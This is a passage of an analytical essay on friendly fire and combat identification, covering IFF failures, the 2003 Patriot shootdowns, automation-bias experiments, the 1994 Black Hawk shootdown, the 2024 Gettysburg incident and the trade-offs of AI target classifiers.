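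The Army's main system also had too few trackers for everyone, partly because the satellites couldn't carry enough data for more. Enemy positions rarely appeared on the map because somebody had to type them in. An area that looked empty could therefore hold an enemy, an untracked friend or a family in a car.

A preliminary analysis attributed about 13 of the 115 American battle deaths in the invasion, or about 11 percent, to friendly fire, compared with 24 percent in the Gulf War. Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, who led US Joint Forces Command, told Congress that there were fewer incidents even though air and ground forces had worked together much more closely. Tracking may well have helped, but so might better training, the heat-reflecting panels on vehicles or a different kind of enemy, and we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed.

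By 2004 the Air Force was preparing to send the positions of ground troops straight to cockpit screens. A pilot ordered to attack a target could then look it up in advance and check for friendly forces nearby. The same display would help him find the target and decide whether to hold fire.

### A corrupted safety device, or a tool that always did both?

A critic could say that armed forces took a device meant to prevent friendly fire and used it to kill more people from farther away. The best evidence for this is that an IFF reply had been a reason to hold fire, but the Gulf War rule apparently let a missing reply count towards a decision to shoot.

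The history of the equipment, however, mostly suggests that identification always served fighting as well as safety, and in the following cases safety was a by-product of better fighting. American engineers had already designed long-range missiles when combat showed that crews couldn't identify their targets. Engine recognition was a targeting aid from the start, because it came with the F-15, a fighter the Air Force designed around the lessons of Vietnam. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1993 that preventing friendly fire was the main justification for almost none of the proposed improvements in military communications.

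The critic's case would be stronger if mistaken attacks had increased once crews could fire at what they couldn't see. In 1991 no coalition fighter shot down a friendly aircraft, but there were only 16 long-range kills, too few to prove much. Even if one in ten such kills were a mistake, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no mistakes in 16.

The critic has a stronger case about people whom the old rule protected and the new evidence may not. A pilot who has to look at his target can recognise an airliner whatever engines it has. Engine recognition may not distinguish a civilian transport from a military one, and an airliner has no military transponder to reply with. A force that stops requiring its pilots to look at their targets therefore needs another way to protect airliners, such as closing the airspace or checking with civilian controllers before anyone fires.

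## How operators behave once an identification aid is fitted

A crew that no longer has to recognise targets by eye may also stop checking them in other ways. An identification aid can then increase friendly fire, even if no enemy exploits it and its owner uses it only for protection.

The best-known cause is automation bias, in which people accept what the machine shows them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction, such as by firing at a friendly aircraft because a screen labels it hostile.

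Loss of skill takes longer to develop. People who seldom identify aircraft without help get worse at it, so they may make mistakes even when they decide to check. Diffusion of responsibility happens in groups, when each person checks less because others are checking too.

Risk compensation can occur even when operators understand the aid correctly. A patrol leader may know exactly how much safer it makes his patrol, and give up some of that safety by attempting a night attack he would otherwise have avoided.

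### A missile system that could fire by itself

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's radar and computer detect and classify objects in the sky. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems as an officer and psychologist. A contractor's engineer told him that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and the computer has more chances to misidentify objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

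That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls caused by classification and identification errors in this mode, but none ended in a friendly-fire shootdown. He thinks the Army came home overconfident. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

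### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

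The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, explains why the computer wrongly classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The computer recognised these missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, although they could have been limited to those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base.

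The crew therefore had less evidence than they seemed to have. The lack of an IFF reply had already helped to produce the missile symbol, since a valid encrypted reply would have prevented that classification. An operator who sees the symbol and then gets no reply may mistake the silence for independent confirmation.

IFF failed at both the interrogating and responding ends. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. A crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure.

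The Patriot battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the battery had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies too.

The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was acting alone.

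It is hard to say how far this was automation bias. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The crew's trust in the machine came largely from that training and from rules that let them fire on its classification. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but they believed a missile was about to hit them and had little evidence against it. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

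### The Navy jet

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley believes commanders wanted targets checked again before anything fired.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, the battalion's command centre agreed, and a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same real missile.

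An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order was meant to allow a second look, but once a launcher was ready, the system fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

Accounts of what was on the screens differ. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference had created a track where there was nothing, and that the Patriot missile's seeker found the jet while searching for that target. If he is right, even a perfect transponder on the jet might not have prevented the launch.

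It is also unclear how large a part a person played in the decision to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly approved the recommendation. The evidence to settle this may not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working.

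Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, had seen the same problem in Kuwait, where false missiles kept appearing on the screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to fire, and they told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

His unnamed Army sources said an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's flight leader also changed to a missile on another battery's display. The officers there had more time, and despite orders to launch, they waited to study the flight data and did not fire.

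These sources were not always reliable, because they also said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which the British inquiry contradicts. But if they were right about the southern battery, their account is the best evidence that checking would have saved White. The same kind of false symbol appeared on the same night, and the crew that examined it held fire.

The next day, according to the same sources, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile symbols on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The symbols were probably friendly aircraft. If some had been real missiles, doing nothing could have been as deadly as trusting the system had been earlier.

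The agreement between the two batteries and the command centre would have been strong evidence if their errors had been independent. If each wrongly sees a missile in one case out of 100, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases when their errors are unrelated, but once in 100 when the errors have a single cause, such as interference or a flaw in shared software. The operators seem to have treated related reports as independent. They may also have checked less because others agreed with them (diffusion of responsibility), but Central Command's summary includes no measure of that.

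### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the campaign. The system had done its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The Board identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, ships and radar aircraft could not reliably share what they detected. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

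A Patriot crew could see the system work perfectly for days and still have good reason to doubt its next missile warning, because friendly aircraft sorties far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile that the Patriots engaged. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

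The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect them to. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

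He also describes pilots losing skill when they rely too much on automatic flight controls. The Patriot crews are a less clear example, since many may never have had the skill to lose. Their training was short and mostly rote drills. Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer say he could not get the system to reproduce the false missiles, so crews couldn't practise handling the error they were most likely to meet.

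Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992 and the shootdowns vindicated him. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses instead on how military software is bought and developed, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in which flaws in that process affected safety. The explanations are compatible, since better software would have produced fewer false missile alarms and better training would have helped crews catch the rest.

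After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so this more or less removed the Patriots from the war. Hawley regards it as luck that no more ballistic missiles came.

The Army later changed the Patriot's procedures and encouraged trainees to question the computer's classifications. According to Brookings, the Patriot manual came to require manual mode against aircraft, while crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. That rule would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. A similar error happened at sea in December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two returning Navy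 jets for anti-ship missiles and shot one down, according to Task & Purpose.

### An extra check or a replacement

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an aid that is 90 percent reliable is adequate as an extra check but disastrous as a replacement. The earlier invented example compared only those two extremes.

Most crews will be somewhere between full attention and none. Let *h* be the share of friendly craft that the crew fails to recognise and *a* the share that the aid fails to recognise. If the crew holds fire whenever either check indicates a friend, and the errors are independent, it attacks *h* × *a* of the friendly craft. The table keeps *a* at 10 percent, as in the earlier example, and shows *h* rising from its previous 2 percent as the crew becomes less careful.

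| Friendly craft the crew fails to recognise, per 100 | Friendly craft attacked, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 (as careful as before) | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 (same as with no aid) |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 (no longer looking) | 10 |

The identification aid does more harm than good only if the crew becomes more than ten times worse at recognising friends. Some complacency is therefore tolerable, so the aid looks safer than the warning suggests.

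But this holds only if the crew's errors are independent of the aid's. Smoke, damage or a missing radio link can make both fail together. Suppose the crew now fails to recognise 10 friendly craft in every 100, and the aid misses the same 10. The crew will attack all 10, as many as if it had relied on the aid alone.

In this model, the aid increases friendly fire only if it changes the crew's behaviour. A crew that stays as careful as before still fails to recognise only 2 friendly craft in 100, so it can't attack more than 2, however badly the aid works and however much its errors overlap with the crew's.

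### Experiments with identification aids

Researchers call relying on an aid too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". The *Vincennes* case is an example of the danger of disuse, since the captain might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's trust in the Patriot with the Navy's preference for human judgment in Aegis, the combat system *Vincennes* carried.

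In the laboratory study *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues looked for both errors with aids that were right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. How much a person should rely on an aid depends on how accurate he is without it. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time on his own, and has to choose between his judgment and the aid's, should follow the 90 percent aid and ignore the 60 percent one.

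Like IFF on aircraft, identification aids for soldiers can recognise only friends. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated one such aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, with an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If no reply came back, the aid reported "unknown", and the participant had to decide what that meant.

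The 24 participants did the task without the aid and with versions of different reliability, and half of them were told how reliable each version was. The researchers measured reliance by response bias, which is a person's readiness to shoot regardless of what the target is. A missing reply is stronger evidence of an enemy when the aid is more reliable, so participants should have been readier to shoot at an "unknown" when using a more reliable version. Those who were told the reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than those who were not.

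Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is seems to help, at least in a simulation where the researchers know the true figure. In war, that figure may be unknown. A crew that had heard how well Mode 4 performed in factory tests would have relied on it far too much in Iraq.

In a more realistic test, reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the system's reliability affected the results. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the set-up shows a problem with treating an aid as an extra check. Soldiers need the aid most in the dark, when their own eyesight is a much weaker check on it, even if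 they are paying full attention.

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants identified ten pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had finished its testing and training.

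People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the recommendations came from AI, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and had used it. In the researchers' statistical model, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

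The rise is better supported than the fall, because very few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 got both knowledge questions fully right, and the highest score was about four standard deviations above the average. The estimate for experts therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

Changing an answer is also not always a sign of automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an aid, and should change a wrong answer when the aid is right. The changes seem at least partly sensible, because participants who got every practice round right changed their answers to match AI recommendations only 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

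Describing the AI system as having undergone "extensive testing and training", rather than as still in training, raised the rate of changed answers by only about 2 percentage points. This suggests that a vague assurance is a poor way to adjust people's trust. Wang and colleagues gave their participants a reliability figure, which is much easier to act on.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Their argument is reasonable for first impressions of an unfamiliar tool, but less convincing for a Patriot crew, whose trust came from months of instruction and who believed that a missile would kill them if they hesitated.

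### Whether an aid makes troops bolder

Risk compensation is harder to study than automation bias. In these experiments, the researchers chose the targets and the conditions, so participants could not react to a better aid by seeking out more danger.

Much of the argument comes from road safety. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that drivers with automated assistance can become distracted, ignore warnings, react more slowly in emergencies and take risks they would otherwise avoid. Only the last is clearly risk compensation. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. He may have accepted the danger for the sake of the film, or believed the car could drive itself, which would be automation bias.

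Drivers are also an imperfect comparison for soldiers. A driver decides how fast to go and whether to look at the road, while a soldier is usually under orders. An identification aid also does not protect against enemy fire, so a soldier who feels safe from his own side still has a strong reason to be careful.

Some indirect evidence comes from the military. A Center for Army Lessons Learned list of the effects of friendly fire, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, includes reluctance to operate in poor visibility or to use supporting weapons, and a loss of aggressiveness. If fear of friendly fire makes troops hold back, an aid that reduces the fear could make them bolder. Pilots in Iraq did react to the danger. Shortly before his death, White emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

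But the list does not measure how large these effects are, and it covers what happens after friendly fire, not after soldiers receive a new device. More boldness is also not necessarily bad, since an army that buys an identification aid may want its troops to stop hesitating. Similarly, if commanders bought the equipment so that fighters could identify targets and open fire from farther away, the longer firing range is not good evidence of risk compensation.

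A direct test would compare similar units with and without an aid, and record how often they chose to operate at night, how close together they moved and how far away they opened fire. It would also have to count friendly-fire incidents, because bolder troops can still be safer overall. In the invented example, an aid used as an extra check cuts attacks on friendly craft from 2 in 100 encounters to 0.2. Ten times as many risky encounters would cancel that gain. If the crew also became so careless that they failed to recognise 10 friendly craft in 100, twice as many encounters would cancel it.

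## Why well-equipped forces still shoot down their own aircraft

A careful crew with a working interrogator can still fire on its own side if nobody has told it where friendly forces are operating. In the US Army's breakdown of 58 incidents from three wars, poor coordination was the main cause far more often than misidentification. Inexperience accounted for another 19 percent and unknown factors for 10 percent.

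Bad navigation was often one of several mistakes that led to a friendly-fire attack, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1990s, American tanks worth millions of dollars had no compass, because a magnetic compass doesn't work inside a 60-ton steel vehicle. A lost crew can drive into another unit's line of fire even if everyone's identification equipment works.

The Army's 58 incidents are a small sample and can't show how often coordination fails among aircraft, which have IFF and usually fly under a controller. The better evidence for aircraft comes from a few incidents that investigators have examined closely.

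### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were keeping Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds, and the helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish civilians. An E-3 radar aircraft was controlling flights in the area. According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), a later GAO review found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification.

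*Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, reconstructs the morning in detail, as does *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five separate arrangements should have protected the helicopters.

The first was the flying schedule. Fighters were supposed to search the zone each day before anyone else flew in it, but the helicopters had permission to go early to a town just inside the border. That morning they continued deeper into Iraq. The schedule gave no times or routes for them, so the F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead.

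IFF should have corrected that belief. The daily orders set one Mode 1 code for flights over Turkey and another for flights inside the zone. Nobody had told the helicopter crews that the change applied to them, so they kept using the Turkish code, as they had long done. The F-15s' Mode 1 query therefore got no friendly reply. The lead pilot also tried the encrypted Mode 4 and saw a friendly reply for only about a second. His wingman got no Mode 4 reply at all, and investigators never established why.

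The two services' crews also could not hear each other. The F-15s' radios hopped between frequencies to resist jamming, which the helicopters' radios could not do. The helicopter crews had also stayed on the frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone, so they never heard the fighter pilots discussing them.

On the E-3, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters had reported to the first and never switched to the second. When mountains hid them from the radar, their label eventually disappeared from the E-3's screens. The lead F-15 pilot then reported a contact, and the second controller said he had nothing there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller said he could now see something. The E-3 was receiving the helicopters' IFF replies by then, but nobody told the F-15 pilots that the helicopters were friendly.

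The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. The leader flew past at high speed and decided that they were Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which resemble a Hind's weapon mounts, and the pilots had little training in recognising helicopters. Each Black Hawk carried six American flags, but the pilots did not see them. When the leader asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied "Tally two", meaning that he could see two helicopters. The leader thought the wingman was agreeing that they were Hinds. Each pilot then fired a missile, about eight minutes after the leader's first report.

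### Drift, and the gaps between controllers

Snook calls the underlying process "practical drift", in which a group's everyday practice slowly departs from the written procedure. Planners write rules for an operation in which every group depends closely on the others. But in daily work the groups seldom meet, so each adapts the rules to its own job. The changes save effort and do no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to reverse them.

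The danger comes from each group's mistaken beliefs about what the others are doing. The F-15 pilots relied on a rule that fighters entered the zone first, but the helicopter crews worked under an exception to it. The helicopter crews assumed that the E-3 was watching over them, but its controllers had no established practice for tracking them. These habits became established over about three years without a shootdown.

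Leveson treats the accident as a failure of control. In her account, pilots, controllers and commanders all act on a mental picture of the situation and need feedback to keep it accurate. That morning their pictures differed, and the organisation had no dependable way to reconcile them. The helicopters belonged to an Army unit that the Air Force commanders did not fully control, and neither of two controllers on the E-3 took responsibility for them.

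Investigators who see an accident as a chain of events will repair different things from those who see a faulty control system. They will fix the individual failures, for example by giving the helicopters the right code. Leveson would expect the same organisation to have another accident in a different way. Fixing individual failures can still help, though. If the Black Hawks had sent the correct Mode 1 reply, the F-15s would probably have held fire, whatever was wrong with the command structure.

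Both accounts were also written with hindsight. People depart from written procedures in nearly every large organisation, usually without disaster. To show that drift raises the risk of an accident, a researcher would have to compare practice with procedure in many similar units, including those that never had one.

### The *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

In December 2024 the US aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* was launching strikes from the Red Sea against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at ships. The cruiser *Gettysburg* ran the carrier group's air defence. On the night of 21–22 December it fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The first missile brought down one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other.

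The Navy published its investigation a year later. Before the shooting, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, four sources of information were working badly:

- The cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults, including a failure to display Mode 5 replies.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept dropping out.
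- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that her helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the missiles were fired.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The people on watch did not know about the IFF fault and, according to The Washington Times (2025), had just taken over in a shift change. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes further failures that had little to do with equipment. The air-defence plan for that night had not reached every unit. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to hunt drones, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship's system showed the two jets as "unknown". The crew then mistook the first one for an anti-ship missile.

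The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if a friend would probably have replied. In the earlier example, where 2 percent of aircraft were enemies, a missing reply raised the chance that an aircraft was an enemy to 29 percent. If the interrogator has failed, no aircraft seems to reply, so the chance stays at 2 percent. The public accounts don't show exactly what the operators saw for each jet, but a crew that trusts a broken system will greatly overestimate the chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy.

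Even a correct identification did not immediately stop the shooting. At 11.25 p.m., according to the Navy's timeline, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

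The cruiser *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's phrase for crew members speaking up to correct one another. The summary doesn't mention the faulty IFF, which officers discussed with reporters on the day of its release. They said the software problem also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

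Investigators held the *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they found his decision was not prudent given the information he had. In the *Vincennes* case, by contrast, Fogarty had excused a captain whose crew gave him bad information. The *Gettysburg* investigators thought the captain could have understood the defects and reduced the danger, but also that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. It has withheld many of the report's conclusions and the penalties for others involved, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the blame.

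### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is public about the two incidents in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

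The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing three people familiar with the initial findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, although many readers had taken "air defenses" to mean missile batteries on the ground. TWZ found the report consistent with the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single pilot may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, but noted that CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed the details.

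Video of the incident suggests that the jets were close enough for the pilot to see, which would make the mistake harder to explain. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* argues that a long-range error would be easier to believe. The Black Hawk case shows that pilots can look straight at an aircraft and misidentify it, but identifying a helicopter among mountains is different from identifying three large fighters. Seven months after the shootdown, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether IFF failed or whether the Kuwaitis knew where the Americans were.

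On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected, and an American drone boat picked him up. Two days later, CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that a full investigation was under way.

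Unnamed sources told Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, that the shooter was probably also an F-16 and that both jets were defending ships and US forces against missiles and drones. *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the official account did not make clear whether anything had hit the jet, although an unnamed official confirmed to the agency that American forces had fired on it. CENTCOM has not disclosed the weapon, the distance or the state of either aircraft's IFF. If the sources are right, both aircraft were of the same type and from the same service, so incompatible equipment like that of the Army and Air Force in 1994 is a less likely explanation.

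### The Pentagon's new term

On the day of that assessment, 6 December, chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would stop using the term "friendly fire". He wrote that there was "nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire" and that American troops deserved the most accurate terminology, as Frank reported. The department now uses "incorrect targeting" to mean an attack by "friendly units" on US or allied forces.

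The new term, "incorrect targeting", is probably no more accurate. In ordinary English, it would also cover a strike on a hospital or an empty field. It also draws attention to the choice of target, which is only the last step. On the *Gettysburg*, that choice came after weeks of equipment faults, and not everyone had received the plan.

### When another check helps

Adding another check after a friendly-fire incident helps more if the new check doesn't fail for the same reasons as the existing ones.

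Suppose, as an invented example, that each check fails to recognise a friendly aircraft 10 percent of the time, and that the force fires only if every check fails. Suppose also that in 1 percent of encounters a shared cause, such as a wrong flying schedule, defeats every check at once. If *c* is the chance of the shared cause, *r* the chance that a check fails when the shared cause is absent, and *n* the number of checks, then

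P(all checks fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*rⁿ*.

Here *c* is 0.01 and *r* is about 0.091, which gives each check its overall failure rate of 10 percent.

| Number of checks | Friends attacked per 10,000, if failures are independent | Friends attacked per 10,000, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 |

The second check is well worth adding in either case. But with the shared cause, the number never falls below 100, however many checks the force adds. If the force already has three checks, a fourth would save only 6 aircraft per 10,000, while halving the chance of the shared cause would save 50.

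In 1994 the main shared cause was the organizational separation between the Army's helicopter unit and the Air Force, which helps to explain the incomplete schedule, the wrong code and the incompatible radios. On the *Gettysburg*, the radar and IFF faults seem to have had different origins, so it was partly bad luck that they occurred on the same night. But the IFF software problem existed across the fleet, so a second ship asked to check the identification might have had the same fault.

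One failed check can also weaken the next. By the time the F-15 leader looked at the helicopters, the schedule, the radio and the IFF had all given him reason to expect an enemy. He then named the helicopter type before asking his wingman to confirm it. Even before anything goes wrong, the controller and the pilots may each take less care if the controller expects the pilots to look for themselves and the pilots count on the controller's radar.

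Shared training has a similar effect. Two pilots who learned to recognise Hinds from the same few pictures are likely to make the same mistake, and two crews trained to expect a missile may both mistake something else for one. But keeping units apart is also dangerous. The Black Hawk crews died partly because they were too separate from the people protecting them. Units need to share positions, codes and plans, but a second observer is most useful if he studies the radar data before hearing the first observer's interpretation. He also has to speak up, which the captain of the *Sides* did not do before *Vincennes* fired on Flight 655.

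## AI that selects targets and AI that spares civilians

A fighter's radar can recognise an engine by comparing its echo with a library of known engines. Developers can similarly train a machine-learning classifier on labelled images until it recognises vehicles, people and buildings in drone and satellite footage. Like engine recognition, this method is noncooperative, but it can also recognise things that a force must normally not attack, such as hospitals.

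### One score for two purposes

The classifier scores each object it finds, for example giving a vehicle a 97 percent chance of being military. Commanders can use the same software to protect civilians or to select targets. They can choose a threshold, such as 95 percent, and put every vehicle that scores below it off limits, or they can sort the vehicles by score and target the highest first.

Suppose a force surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. Its rules allow at most 5 percent of the vehicles on its target list to be civilian.

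| Classifier and threshold | Military vehicles listed | Civilian vehicles listed | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, strict | 400 | 9 | 2% |
| Old, loose | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| New, strict | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| New, loose | 900 | 45 | 5% |

With the old classifier, only the strict threshold satisfies the rule. The new classifier also satisfies it at the loose threshold. If the force switches to that threshold, it can attack 900 military vehicles instead of 400, but it will also attack 45 civilian vehicles instead of 9. If it used the new classifier at the strict threshold, it would attack 2 civilian vehicles.

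The scores can also be badly wrong. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's performance often drops sharply in conditions unlike its training data, even when a person would think the differences irrelevant. Tuning can make this worse. A model trained on many landscapes but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe may do poorly in the tropics, and its users may not notice because they can't easily see why it assigned a label.

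### Maven, from Somalia to Iran

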